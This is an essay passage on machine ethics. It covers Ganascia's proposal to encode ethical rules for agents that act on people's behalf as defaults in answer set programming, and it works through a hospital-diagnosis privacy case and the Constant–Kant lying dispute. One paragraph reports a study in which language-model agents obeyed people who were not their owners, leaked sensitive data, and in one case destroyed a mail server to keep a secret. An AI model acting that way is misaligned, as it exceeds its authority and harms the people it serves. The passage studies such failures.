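# Ethical rules in logic for artificial agents that act on people's behalf

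## Agents that act for people, and the problem of conflicting rules

Computational ethics, which most authors now call machine ethics, is the study of programmed rules and decision procedures that artificial agents should follow. An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. In one branch of the subject, researchers write ethical rules in formal logic so that a computer can work out which rule applies in a given situation. In 2006 and 2007, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at University Paris VI, proposed a logic-based approach that would treat ethical rules the way people treat most everyday generalisations, which they assume hold until something shows that the case is an exception.

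An agent's ethical code is the set of ethical rules that people have chosen for it. A code is hard to write for an intermediary agent, which acts for one person in dealings with others by passing on information or taking actions. Examples include a program that answers mail and books meetings, and a hospital robot that brings patients their medication. The person the agent acts for is its user, and anyone else it deals with is a third party. Much of the information it passes on is about a person, who may be neither the user nor a third party. For example, a manager's agent might tell a client that a meeting is off because a colleague is ill. The manager is the user and the client is the third party, but the colleague, who never dealt with the agent, may have the most at stake. An ethical code for an intermediary agent therefore has to cover its service to the user, its honesty towards the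 third party and its handling of personal information.

In *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015) observe that designers build artificial agents to achieve goals on behalf of human users or operators, where an operator is a professional who directs the agent. In a hospital it can be unclear who the user is. If a nurse tells a care robot to fetch a patient's medication, the nurse is the operator and the patient is the user, even if the patient never gives the robot an order.

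Secretaries and nurses have long acted on other people's behalf. A secretary knows where her employer is and decides which callers should know it too. A nurse carries out a doctor's instructions for a patient and then faces the patient's relatives. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, the philosophers Johnson and Powers model the morality of computer agents on human representatives of this kind, such as lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers. Such people act under what philosophers call role morality, which means that they pursue the client's interests instead of their own, within the limits of the role. The client authorises a range of activities and provides the information they require, much as a user does with a program.

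Johnson and Powers point to some of the differences between human representatives and computer agents. A human representative is often responsible for finding out what she needs to know and keeping it up to date, whereas a program depends on its design and the person it serves for this. A client can sue a representative who falls below an accepted standard of diligence. Computer agents had no such standards, and Johnson and Powers suggest developing them, perhaps before anyone puts the agents to work. They also ask whether a program can "know" when to give up information about its client, for example to a government or a marketing agency. A good secretary decides this by using unwritten exceptions that nobody taught her as rules.

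### The elves and the three demands

Ganascia came to the problem through office software. In March 2006, a Stanford symposium on what had gone wrong in artificial intelligence included a talk about "elves", personal agents that managed people's diaries, fixed appointments, found meeting rooms and organised travel. Ganascia retold two of the failures in a short paper from the same year, *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents*. One elf rang its user at 3 a.m. to tell him that his ten o'clock flight would be late. Another did not recognise that its user was in his office but unavailable because he had an important project to finish.

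Milind Tambe's retrospective on the project, *Electric Elves* (2008), describes almost a dozen agents that ran continually from June to December 2000 at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California, each assisting one person. The designers had meant to study how software agents coordinate as a team. Once the agents were working in a real office, privacy, social norms and how much an agent should decide by itself became research problems that the designers had not planned for.

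The 3 a.m. call was accurate and authorised. The flight was late, the user was the right person to tell, and the day before he would have accepted the rule "tell the user when his flight is delayed". A secretary with the same rule would have waited until morning, unless the news called for immediate action. In the other case, she would probably have told callers that he was in a meeting. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) discusses this kind of small lie, using the example of someone who wants to work undisturbed and tells everybody that he has appointments. He asks whether the lie is justified and, if so, when and why.

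Agents that run on language models have access to much more than a diary, and they fail in comparable ways. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the power to execute commands. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. On the study's website, the research group Bau Lab (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret, and attributes the episode to correct values and very poor judgment. The study was exploratory and partly adversarial by design, so its eleven case studies show that these failures happen but not how often. The mail-server case still resembles the 3 a.m. call, because in both an agent followed a defensible rule without the limits that a person would have taken for granted.

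Ganascia's larger complaint was that people make many conflicting demands of such agents. We want a personal robot to defend and help its master like a faithful dog, to protect privacy by restricting access to personal data, to tell the truth whenever someone asks, and not to spread false information. He argued that these demands clash because people's security requires total transparency, while a personal servant sometimes has to lie to protect its master's private life.

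That argument is quick and uses security only as a reason. "Total transparency" is a strong reading of what security needs, since a hospital can check who comes onto a ward without publishing its list of patients. Privacy and truth conflict so sharply because of how Ganascia words the duty of truth. An agent that must answer every question truthfully will have to reveal things, but it could keep quiet if its only duty were never to state a falsehood. Ganascia comes close to this point in the 2007 paper, where he writes that most people would say artificial agents shouldn't lie, and then asks whether they have to tell all they know.

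He gives two brief examples, web agents that have to respect privacy and hospital agents that have to respect patients and their pain. The hospital example involves more than information, since an agent that gives care can hurt someone by what it does as well as by what it tells them. The demand for loyal service without deceit is also still current. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes in ordinary prose how Anthropic wants its language model Claude to behave, the company asks Claude to be helpful to those it works "with or on behalf of" while avoiding deceptive actions.

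### Names for the field, and Moor's distinction

Work in this area goes by three similar names, which can be distinguished using the example of the health card, which can show which doctor a person visited and what treatment she had. Computer ethics deals with the ethical consequences of the spread of computers, and one of its questions would be whether a society should issue such cards. Computational ethics deals with the conduct of artificial agents, including what an agent that can read the card may do with its contents. A computational model of ethics is a program that reproduces an ethical system, such as Kant's, so that one can run it and see what follows from that system about showing the card.

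Ganascia drew these distinctions in 2007. A year earlier he had used "computational ethics" to mean modelling ethical systems with programs, in nearly the same words he later used for "computational model of ethics". The two activities overlap, since anyone who wants a machine to follow an ethical code must first express that code in a program. But the change in terminology hides a limit of the early work. The 2007 paper is mainly a model of ethical theories, and Ganascia says that it does not directly deal with rules for web or hospital agents, though its method could be useful in designing them.

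In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor separates implicit from explicit ethical agents, a distinction that bears more directly on design. An implicit ethical agent avoids doing wrong because its designers built the precaution in. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a more popular version of the paper, gives the example of a cash machine, which checks the customer's funds, pays out the right amount and often limits the day's withdrawals, all without any representation of honesty or theft. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles or rules of conduct to the facts of different situations and works out a resolution when those principles or rules conflict. Moor also has a weaker category for anything whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that makes its owner punctual, and a stronger one for beings with consciousness and free will,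 such as normal adult humans. He advises researchers to aim for explicit agents and leave the question of consciousness open.

An intermediary agent may not need to be explicit. A scheduling program that cannot open medical entries will never leak one, and its designers can promise this in advance. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) prefer implicit agents because developers can evaluate the moral choices while they build the agent. They accept explicit ethical reasoning as the only option where the agent's surroundings are unpredictable or too complex. An agent that takes questions from anyone who writes to it seems to work in such surroundings. The program that cannot open medical entries also cannot show one to a clinic nurse who needs to see it. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and a cash machine with enough special cases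 would begin to look like a reasoner with rules.

Moor thought the most serious objection to the project was that computers lack common-sense knowledge, which is roughly what the elf lacked at 3 a.m. He replied that an explicit agent might still do well enough in a limited set of situations, and that people could find out by testing it. They could compare its decisions with human judgments or, better in his view, ask it to justify its decisions. Logic is attractive here because the steps a program takes to reach a conclusion are also a record of its reasons.

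### Tuesday at ten

Suppose a scheduling agent acts for a woman by reading her diary, answering messages about her availability and moving her meetings. She has a hospital appointment on Tuesday at ten, and the diary entry includes her diagnosis. Her employer asks the agent why she is away then.

The patient is both the user and the person the information is about, and the employer is the third party. The agent could give the diagnosis. It could say that she has a medical appointment, which is true but already reveals something, or that she is unavailable. It could decline to give a reason, but if it explains all her other absences, the employer may draw conclusions from the refusal. It could also make up a training course as the reason.

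Small changes to the case alter what most people would want from the agent. If a nurse at the clinic asks while preparing for the appointment, the agent should give her the diagnosis. Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as contextual integrity starts from this dependence on the setting. If the patient operates a crane and the treatment makes her drowsy, her employer has a safety reason to know something about her condition, though perhaps not the name of the illness. Ganascia's demand for transparency in the service of security then applies to some extent.

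### Where classical logic breaks down

A program needs the case in a stricter form. A fact is a statement that the program takes as given. The full answer to the employer's question is the diagnosis, so one fact is:

`asks(employer, diagnosis)`

A rule gives a conclusion that follows when certain conditions hold. The conclusion stands to the left of the arrow and the conditions to the right. "Always tell the truth", in the strong sense of answering whoever asks, becomes:

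`tell(P, F) ← asks(P, F)`

The capital letters are variables, placeholders for any person P and any piece of information F, and `tell` is short for "the agent is to tell truthfully". A derivation is a chain of steps from facts through rules to a conclusion. Put the employer for P and the diagnosis for F, and the condition matches the fact, so the conclusion follows that the agent is to tell the employer the diagnosis. The sign ¬ means "it is false that", and a contradiction is a statement together with its own negation. "Do not reveal a diagnosis" is a rule without conditions:

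`¬tell(P, diagnosis)`

Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, now allows this derivation:

1. `tell(employer, diagnosis)`, from the rule about truth and the employer's question.
2. `¬tell(employer, diagnosis)`, from the rule about diagnoses.
3. `tell(employer, password)`, from lines 1 and 2.

The third line follows even though the first two contain no information about passwords. An "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true, so line 1 yields "the agent is to tell the employer the diagnosis, or it is to tell the employer the password". Line 2 rules out the first part, which leaves the second. The same two steps can prove any other statement, including that the agent is not to reveal the password or that it is to cancel the appointment. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. A secretary with the same two rules would hesitate over the diagnosis but still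 keep the password secret, whereas a single conflict leaves a program that reasons classically without guidance on any question.

Adding another rule does not help, because in classical logic a conclusion that can be derived stays derivable whatever is added. Even with a rule that privacy comes first with employers, line 1 could still be derived. Ganascia proposed that the most specific of several conflicting rules should govern the case. He saw the difficulty in this proposal, writing that such a set of rules is contradictory because the general rule may apply in every situation.

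Another way to resolve conflicts is to rank the rules in a fixed order. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have this form: a robot must not harm humans, must obey them unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Moor thinks these laws are inadequate because a robot that took the first one literally might travel the world preventing harm to strangers, or block its owner's plans because they carried some risk. The patient's case shows a separate weakness, in the ranking itself. Even with only two rules, neither order suits both the employer and the clinic nurse. Ranking privacy above truth keeps the diagnosis from both of them, while the reverse order reveals it to both.

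The rule about diagnoses should hold for the employer but allow an exception for the nurse, without anyone having to list every exception in advance. In *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, Ganascia (2007) says that ethical rules are commonly regarded as default rules, which allow exceptions. He used a logic in which earlier conclusions can be withdrawn when new facts are added, so that he could run such rules on a computer and compare what several ethical theories recommend about lying.

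## How logic represents a rule that has exceptions

A logic is non-monotonic if new premises can remove earlier conclusions. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner's 2009 primer, *Answer Set Programming*, connects such logics with reasoning from incomplete knowledge, where people draw conclusions early and give some up as they learn more.

Raymond Reiter's default logic is one of the best known. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which became a journal article in 1980, treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn. A default rule in his logic has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. For the scheduling agent it could be:

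`asked(X) : ¬exempt(X) / tell(X)`

If someone has asked for a piece of information, and the agent can consistently assume that the information is not exempt, then the agent must disclose it. The agent can make this assumption as long as it has no proof that the information is exempt, so it doesn't have to prove that the information is not exempt.

Checking the assumption is circular, because the agent has to compare it with all its beliefs, including those that other defaults have yet to produce. Reiter avoids this by guessing the complete set of beliefs first and then testing the guess. The test builds the smallest set that contains the given facts and everything that follows from them logically. That set must also contain the consequent of every default whose prerequisite is already in it and whose justifications the guess does not contradict. If this set equals the guess, the guess is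 an extension. The lecture slides *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* write this condition as E = G(E), where E is the guess and G(E) is the set built from it.

In 1988, Gelfond and Lifschitz gave a similar definition for logic programs in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*. Lifschitz recalls in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming* that several researchers, including the philosopher Kit Fine, had the idea independently. Programmers later wrote efficient solvers for it, which became the basis of answer set programming (ASP), the form of logic programming that Ganascia used. Given a set of rules, an ASP solver computes every answer set, which is a coherent set of conclusions that the rules support.

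### Two kinds of negation

ASP has two ways to deny a statement: classical negation, written ¬, and negation as failure, written `not`, which means that the solver cannot derive the statement. Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, illustrates the difference with a library catalogue that records which books are on loan but not which books are *not* on loan. If the catalogue has no loan recorded for a book, negation as failure lets us conclude that the book is available, but classical negation does not.

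| What the agent has on record | `not private(X)` | `¬private(X)` |
|---|---|---|
| X is private | does not hold | does not hold |
| X is not private | holds | holds |
| nothing about X | holds | does not hold |

The two forms of negation differ only in the last row, which is the most important one for an ethical code. Suppose a hospital agent may give penicillin if a doctor has prescribed it and the patient is not allergic. With `not allergic`, the agent gives the prescribed drug to an unconscious patient whose record doesn't mention allergies. With `¬allergic`, it waits until someone has recorded that she has no allergy, and the wait may harm her too. *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1991) added classical negation to logic programs because programs with only negation as failure could not deal directly with incomplete information.

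### Computing an answer set by hand

Here is the rule about answering questions with one exception, and an exception to the exception:

```
tell(X)   :- asked(X), not exempt(X).
exempt(X) :- private(X), not emergency.
asked(diagnosis).
private(diagnosis).
```

The sign `:-` is the keyboard form of the arrow, and a comma means "and". The solver first replaces the variable X with each constant in the program, a step called grounding. The only constant here is `diagnosis`, so grounding leaves two rules and two facts.

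Next comes a candidate, a set of statements that might be an answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz test it by simplifying the program in two steps:

1. Delete every rule that contains `not B` for some statement B in the candidate.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.

The result is the reduct. Since it contains no `not`, it has exactly one smallest set of conclusions, found by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. The candidate is an answer set if it equals that set. Gelfond and Lifschitz explain this in terms of belief: if I believe B, a rule that requires `not B` is useless to me, and if I don't believe B, the condition is trivially met. My beliefs are rational if the simplified premises lead to exactly those beliefs.

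One candidate is {asked, private, exempt}, leaving out the word "diagnosis" for brevity. Step 1 deletes the first rule because it contains `not exempt` and `exempt` is in the candidate. The second rule loses its condition `not emergency` and becomes `exempt :- private`. The smallest set of conclusions is then {asked, private, exempt}, which matches the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set. It does not contain `tell`, so the agent stays silent.

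The candidate {asked, private, tell} fails because both rules remain, as `tell :- asked` and `exempt :- private`, and they also yield `exempt`, which the candidate lacks.

A third candidate, {asked, private, emergency, tell}, fails the test because nothing supports `emergency`. In the reduct, the second rule disappears and the first becomes `tell :- asked`, so the smallest set is {asked, private, tell}. The candidate would still fit Ganascia's informal description of an answer set as a minimal set of statements that satisfies all the rules, because it satisfies both rules and no smaller part of it does so while keeping the facts. Without the stricter test, an agent could justify the disclosure by inventing an emergency that nobody has reported.

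Adding the fact `emergency` removes the second rule from the reduct of any candidate that contains `emergency`. `exempt` then loses its only support, so the one answer set is {asked, private, emergency, tell}, and the agent tells. The conclusion `exempt` no longer follows once the fact is added.

The example is crude as an ethical code. `emergency` has no patient attached to it, so one person's heart attack would release everybody's private data to whoever asks. The program also discloses by default. If nobody has marked the diagnosis as private, the solver cannot derive `exempt`, and the agent tells the employer. A more careful designer could replace the first rule with these two:

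```
tell(X) :- asked(X), ¬private(X).
tell(X) :- asked(X), emergency.
```

Outside an emergency, the agent now does not share unlabelled items. It even withholds the office telephone number until someone records that the number is not private. The designer can relax this for one class of information at a time, for example by adding a rule that office details are not private unless the solver can derive that they are. In ASP, the assumption about missing information is visible in the program, where people can debate it, but they must choose it separately for each kind of fact.

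### Two rules that block each other

In the program above, the second rule could block the first but not the other way round. Suppose instead that each rule holds unless the other applies:

```
tell(X)     :- asked(X), not withhold(X).
withhold(X) :- private(X), not tell(X).
```

The two facts about the diagnosis are still `asked` and `private`. For the candidate {asked, private, tell}, step 1 deletes the second rule and reduces the first to `tell :- asked`. The facts and this rule produce exactly the candidate, so it is an answer set. The same steps with the rules swapped show that {asked, private, withhold} is also an answer set. A candidate with both `tell` and `withhold` fails because step 1 deletes both rules, leaving no support for either conclusion. A candidate with neither fails because both rules remain and produce both conclusions. There are therefore exactly two answer sets. The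 agent gives the diagnosis in one and withholds it in the other.

Gelfond and Lifschitz regarded programs like this as outside the scope of their definition, which they meant to pick out a single intended model. They thought it hardly possible to choose between the two models in a reasonable way, because the two rules are symmetrical. ASP programmers came to value having more than one answer set, since a program can describe a puzzle or a timetabling problem and each answer set is then a solution. For ethical rules, two answer sets mean that the code permits two incompatible courses of action, and someone still has to choose between them.

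A program may also have no answer set. The rule `tell :- not tell`, "tell if you do not tell", has none, because assuming the agent does not tell makes the rule conclude that it does, and assuming it tells removes the rule's only support for telling. Programmers can also rule out answer sets with constraints, which are rules with nothing to the left of the arrow. A constraint states that its conditions cannot all hold in any answer set (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*). The constraint `:- tell(X), private(X), not emergency` would leave only the answer set in which the agent withholds the diagnosis. A second constraint against withholding anything that someone has asked for would rule out that one too, leaving the agent without guidance.

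### Choosing among answer sets

An agent could act only on what all the answer sets share, which is a sceptical policy, or it could pick one set, which is a credulous policy. The philosopher Richmond Thomason discusses both in a 2012 review of John Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. By default Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, so default logic yields one extension in which Nixon is a pacifist and another in which he isn't. A sceptic draws no conclusion about his pacifism, and a credulous reasoner adopts one of the two extensions, perhaps arbitrarily.

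Both policies cause problems for an intermediary agent. A credulous agent might withhold the diagnosis on Monday and reveal it when the employer asks again on Tuesday. A sceptical agent derives neither `tell` nor `withhold`, and stays silent only because doing nothing here means staying silent. In planning, scepticism can have worse results. Suppose there are two good ways to free the patient from her ten o'clock meeting: move it to Wednesday and tell the client, or send a colleague and brief him. The plans share only the step of taking her out of the meeting, and an agent that took only that step would leave the client waiting with no one coming. Thomason similarly objects that the common part of several plans may not be a coherent plan, while an arbitrary choice ignores that some plans are better than others.

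He also describes a complication, called reinstatement, that makes it hard to define a cautious reasoner. A reasoner that refuses to rely on weak defaults can reach conclusions that a less sceptical one would not. In the first program of this section, for example, an agent might distrust the default that private items are exempt and drop that rule. It could then no longer derive `exempt`, so it would tell the employer the diagnosis.

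Explicit priorities settle more cases. Horty ranks default rules, so that a stronger one overrides a weaker one, and the ranking may leave some pairs unranked. If the Quaker default has priority, only the extension with a pacifist Nixon remains. In ASP a programmer can get the same effect by letting only the weaker rule give way:

```
withhold(X) :- private(X).
tell(X)     :- asked(X), not withhold(X).
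```

The single answer set now contains `withhold(diagnosis)`. But privacy above truth is still a fixed order, and it gives the wrong result for the clinic nurse, as the earlier fixed rankings did. Horty's paper *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) allows priorities themselves to be derived by default reasoning. A code could then normally put privacy first, but put answering first when a member of the treating staff asks. This requires a second layer of rules about which rule wins, and those rules can also conflict.

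Ganascia's own criterion, that the most specific rule should govern, comes from Benjamin Constant, who argued against Immanuel Kant in a dispute about lying that morality has many principles, some more general than others. One rule is more specific than another if every case that meets its conditions also meets the other's, but not the reverse. "Tell a clinic nurse who is preparing an appointment" is more specific than "tell a clinic nurse", so it governs when the two conflict. The conditions themselves determine the order, so the rules need no separate ranking.

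However, specificity does not settle the conflict on Tuesday. People ask about things that are not private, and they don't ask about many things that are, so neither `asked(X)` nor `private(X)` is the narrower condition. A designer could add a rule for the overlap, "if someone asks about a private item, withhold it", which would be more specific than both. But "if someone asks about a private item, tell it" would be just as specific, so specificity would give priority to whichever of the two the designer wrote.

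The same problem arises if the patient's sister is a nurse at the clinic. One rule requires the agent to answer clinic nurses, and another forbids it to reveal diagnoses to relatives without the patient's consent. Some nurses are not relatives and most relatives are not nurses, so neither rule is more specific and the agent has two answer sets. Most people would want to know whether the sister is treating the patient that day or is just curious, but neither rule covers this. Even when one rule is clearly narrower, it may be the worse one. "Reveal a diagnosis to an employer who pays for the treatment" is more specific than "do not reveal a diagnosis", and many patients would object to it. Preferring the more specific rule works well when someone wrote it as a considered exception to the broad one, but this is a convention for reading such a code and gives no independent reason to accept the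 exception.

### The cost of solving

Richer rules may take a solver more work. The programs that take the least work are stratified, meaning that no conclusion depends, through any chain of rules, on its own negation. The first program of this section is stratified because `tell` depends on `not exempt`, `exempt` depends on `not emergency`, and the chain ends there. A solver can work through such a program layer by layer without guessing, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the ground program. Gelfond and Lifschitz note that a stratified program has exactly one answer set.

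The two rules that block each other form a loop through `not`, and such loops can make the solver search through candidate answer sets. A ground program with n different statements has 2ⁿ candidates, about a million for twenty statements. Checking one candidate is quick, as the hand computation suggests. Problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check belong to the class NP, and deciding whether a ground program of this kind has an answer set is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in that class. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The sceptical policy is similarly hard to apply, because deciding whether a conclusion holds in every answer set is coNP-complete.

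ASP also allows disjunction, an "or" to the left of the arrow. One such rule would be:

`tell(X) or withhold(X) :- asked(X), private(X).`

The reduct of a disjunctive program may have several minimal sets of conclusions, so to check a candidate the solver must confirm that no proper subset of it also satisfies the reduct. This check is coNP-complete in the worst case. Deciding whether an answer set exists is then complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that theorists believe is harder than NP. The diagnosis does not need this extra expressive power, since the disjunctive rule and the two blocking rules yield the same two answer sets.

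All these results apply to the program after grounding, which can itself take a lot of computation. A rule about any person and any item of information has a million ground instances if there are 500 people and 2,000 items, although solvers are designed to skip irrelevant ones. Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard ordinary cases are. Beiser and Penz (2025) point out in *Making LLMs Reason?* that highly efficient solvers exist for propositional satisfiability, which is also NP-complete, and Eiter and colleagues report that ASP solvers handle large instances.

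The better argument for keeping an ethical code stratified is that it always gives one answer. Easier computation is a weaker argument, because a code with a few dozen rules is unlikely to strain a solver. Ganascia suggests local stratification, a slightly looser condition, as a formal requirement that would guarantee at least one decision in every situation. That guarantee no longer holds once designers add constraints, because a constraint can remove the only answer set. A stratified program also has no ties only because its designers had to resolve every one in advance, including those on which they had no settled view.

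### Reasons, principles and particular cases

Horty uses default logic to explain what a reason is. On his account, a reason is the premise of a default rule that someone uses to reach a conclusion. When the agent tells the diagnosis in an emergency, the employer's question is a reason for telling it. A reason can lose its force in two ways. A stronger default may override it by supporting the opposite conclusion, as the Quaker default did with the Republican one. Or something may undercut it, so that it stops counting even though nothing supports the opposite conclusion. If the employer's message turns out to be an automatic test of the mail system, the agent no longer has a reason to answer, but it hasn't gained a reason for secrecy. In the first program, `exempt` undercuts the rule for telling by blocking it without deriving any prohibition.

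Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether right and wrong depend on general principles. Generalists hold that they do. Particularists hold that reasons depend so much on context that the search for true principles without exceptions is hopeless. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues from holism, the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it.

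The small program about the diagnosis shows a gap in that argument. In the program, someone's question is a reason to tell them the information if it is not exempt, and no reason if it is. This is how Dancy says reasons behave, but two fixed rules produce the whole pattern, so holism alone does not refute general principles. Horty applies his account of reasons to Dancy's argument and, as Thomason reports, defends a more moderate position.

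In the 2007 paper, Ganascia suggests that formalising ethical systems with modern AI techniques may be a way to overcome the opposition between particularism and generalism, though he does not try to prove either side right. Default rules with justified exceptions could keep a general prohibition on lying and still recommend a lie when telling the truth would violate another duty.

Default rules answer the simple objection that a single justified lie refutes the rule against lying, but they don't answer the stronger particularist claim. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularists as holding that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature gives rise to a reason. An ASP program is a statement in finite terms. It always yields the same answer sets from the same facts, and anyone could rewrite its defaults and exceptions as one long principle about those facts. A committed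 particularist would therefore reject the program, even though default rules give the generalist a better kind of principle.

Particularists have tried to use defaults themselves. If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, then cruelty and the colour of someone's shoelaces seem to be on the same footing, so some particularists say that cruelty is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Turning on Default Reasons* that most versions of this distinction are implausible or too weak to help. In *Particularism and Default Reasons*, which Ganascia cites for the view that ethical rules are defaults, Vayrynen (2004) examines the proposal that default reasons rest on expectations of what is normal. He argues that "normal" cannot mean "in most actual cases". For example, exceptions to confidentiality might outnumber ordinary cases on an emergency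 ward, and confidentiality would still be the default. Vayrynen concludes that appeals to default reasons do not support particularism over its rivals, because how widely a default reason holds depends on how the world happens to be.

Dyoub and colleagues associate generalism with top-down systems, in which programmers implement an ethical theory, and particularism with bottom-up systems, which learn from cases. They recommend a hybrid of the two. The comparison with particularism is loose, because a system that learns rules from cases still ends up with rules.

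### Exceptions nobody has listed

Designers face a practical version of the particularist's doubt, whatever their philosophy. In his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky said that logic, even non-monotonic logic, was unsuitable for common-sense knowledge. His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions someone might think of. An ethical code has the same problem. The rule about flight delays needed an exception for sleeping users, then one for delays that call for immediate action, and perhaps another for a user who is awake in a different time zone.

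John McCarthy took up the challenge in a draft, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), using circumscription, his own form of non-monotonic logic. Circumscription assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. The general rule can then be that a bird flies unless it is abnormal, with separate statements specifying what makes a bird abnormal. In the agent's program, `exempt` plays the same role as abnormality. If the designers later decide that a colleague's secrets deserve protection even in an emergency, they can add one line, `exempt(X) :- colleague_secret(X)`, without changing the rule about telling.

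That is a good answer to the complaint that the list is never finished, since the program runs with an unfinished list and people can extend it. But the agent still follows its default when an exception is missing, so it will ring at 3 a.m. until somebody adds a line about sleeping users. A catch-all exception, such as "unless telling would cause harm", would still require further rules or a human judge to apply it, because "harm" is an open-textured term, meaning that nobody has settled in advance how it applies to new cases.

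Learning exceptions from experience is difficult because an exception to a default can look like evidence against it. Thomason asks what distinguishes the two, and doubts that anyone has a good answer. If a user complains about three calls in a row, the agent may have met three exceptions, or its rule about calling may be wrong.

Designers can still decide what the agent does when no listed exception applies and the case looks unfamiliar. If the agent is deciding whether to share information, withholding it is often safer, because the agent can disclose a diagnosis later but can't undo the disclosure. A hospital agent that delivers medication may have no such safe option, since a missed dose can do as much harm as a wrong one. In that case, it may be sensible for the agent to call a nurse by default.

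## One question about lying under three ethical theories

In the eighteenth century, Constant and Kant disagreed about whether you may lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. Constant argued that the duty to tell the truth does not extend to the murderer because "no one has a right to a truth that harms others" (quoted in Wright, *Rightful Machines*, 2018). Kant answered in a late essay that truthfulness is an unconditional duty. Ganascia moves the case to occupied France, where the Gestapo asks about a friend you have hidden in your home. In 2007 he wrote three short ASP programs about it, based on the ethics of Aristotle, Kant and Constant, and tested them on a solver.

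### Aristotle: comparing the worst consequences

Ganascia takes Aristotle to mean that we should look at all the actions open to us and choose the least unjust. Slightly abridged, with clearer variable names and a misprint in the second rule corrected, the program begins:

```
act(X, Goal, Action) :- solve_goal(X, Goal, Action), not unjust(Action).
:- act(X, Goal, Action), act(X, Goal, Other), Action != Other.
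```

Person X does an action for a goal if the action achieves the goal and the solver cannot derive that the action is unjust. The second line is a constraint that stops anyone from doing two different actions for the same goal. The goal here is to answer the question, which a person can do only by telling the truth or lying.

```
just(Action)   :- worst_consequence(Action, C), worst_consequence(Other, D),
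                  worse(D, C), not unjust(Action).
unjust(Action) :- worst_consequence(Action, C), worst_consequence(Other, D),
                  worse(C, D), not just(Action).
```

An action can count as just if another action's worst consequence is worse, and as unjust if another action's worst consequence is less bad. Applying either rule blocks the other, so when both conditions hold, the solver may choose either label.

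```
not_worst_consequence(Action, C) :- consequence(Action, C),
                  consequence(Action, D), worse(D, C), not worse(C, D).
worst_consequence(Action, C) :- consequence(Action, C),
                  not not_worst_consequence(Action, C).
```

A consequence counts as one of an action's worst unless the same action has another consequence that is worse. If two consequences each count as worse than the other, that comparison excludes neither.

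The facts of the case come next, with `"I"` standing for the person at the door:

```
obliged(X) :- act(X, question(X), Action).
:- not obliged("I").
consequence(Action, Action).
consequence(tell("I", truth), murder).
```

Despite its name, `obliged` records only that a person has answered. The constraint below it rules out every answer set in which "I" does not answer. The last two lines make every action a consequence of itself and make murder a consequence of telling the truth.

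Finally, the program needs values:

```
worse(tell(X, lie), Y) :- not better(tell(X, lie), Y).
worse(murder, Y)       :- not better(murder, Y).
better(Y, Y).
```

Lying counts as worse than any other action unless the solver can derive that lying is better, and the same goes for murder. The third line only stops an action from counting as worse than itself. Nothing in the program ranks lying against murder, so each counts as worse than the other.

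The worst consequence of the truth is therefore murder, and the worst consequence of the lie is the lie itself. Since each is worse than the other, the solver can label either answer just or unjust:

| | Truth is just | Truth is unjust |
|---|---|---|
| **Lie is just** | two answers, ruled out | "I" lies |
| **Lie is unjust** | "I" tells the truth | no answer, ruled out |

Half of the answer sets contain the truth and half contain the lie. There can be more than two answer sets because the solver also labels actions that do not affect the answer, such as committing a murder oneself.

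Ganascia breaks the tie by adding `better(tell(X, lie), murder)`. A lie is then no longer worse than murder, so no action has a worse outcome than telling the truth, and telling the truth cannot be just. "I" must still answer, so every remaining answer set contains the lie. He says that no general principle supports the added line and that someone has to state the preference without justification.

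The constraint that forces an answer also affects the result. If saying nothing counted as a way of dealing with the question and had no bad consequences, it would never be unjust and the agent would always choose it. Philosophers usually exclude this by stipulating that silence would give the friend away. But if two responses are harmless, such as saying nothing and asking the officer to come back later, the program has no answer set. Neither response is unjust, so the first rule selects both, but the constraint forbids doing both.

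Wright quotes a different default from Ganascia's journal article, in which a lie is worse than any other action except murder. She reports that an agent with this default always tells the truth. But the rule seems to support lying, because it removes the only comparison that could have made telling the truth just. If murder still counts as worse than a lie, the agent should lie.

### Kant: a maxim for everyone

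Kant wanted a foundation for ethics that did not depend on a prior list of good and bad things. Ganascia therefore drops `worse`, `better` and `unjust`, and lets people act on maxims, the principles they adopt for themselves:

```
act(X, Goal, Action) :- solve_goal(X, Goal, Action),
                        maxim_will(X, Goal, Action).
maxim_will(X, question(X), tell(X, S)) :-
                        maxim_will("I", question("I"), tell("I", S)).
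```

Under the first rule, people act on their maxims. The second represents Kant's categorical imperative, a test of whether you could will your maxim to become a law for everybody. If "I" answers questions with a lie, so does every other person X.

Two disjunctive rules let the solver adopt or reject a maxim of telling the truth and a maxim of lying, and a constraint stops "I" from adopting both. The remaining rules test the society that results:

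```
untrust(X)  :- maxim_will(X, Goal, tell(X, lie)).
trust(X)    :- not untrust(X).
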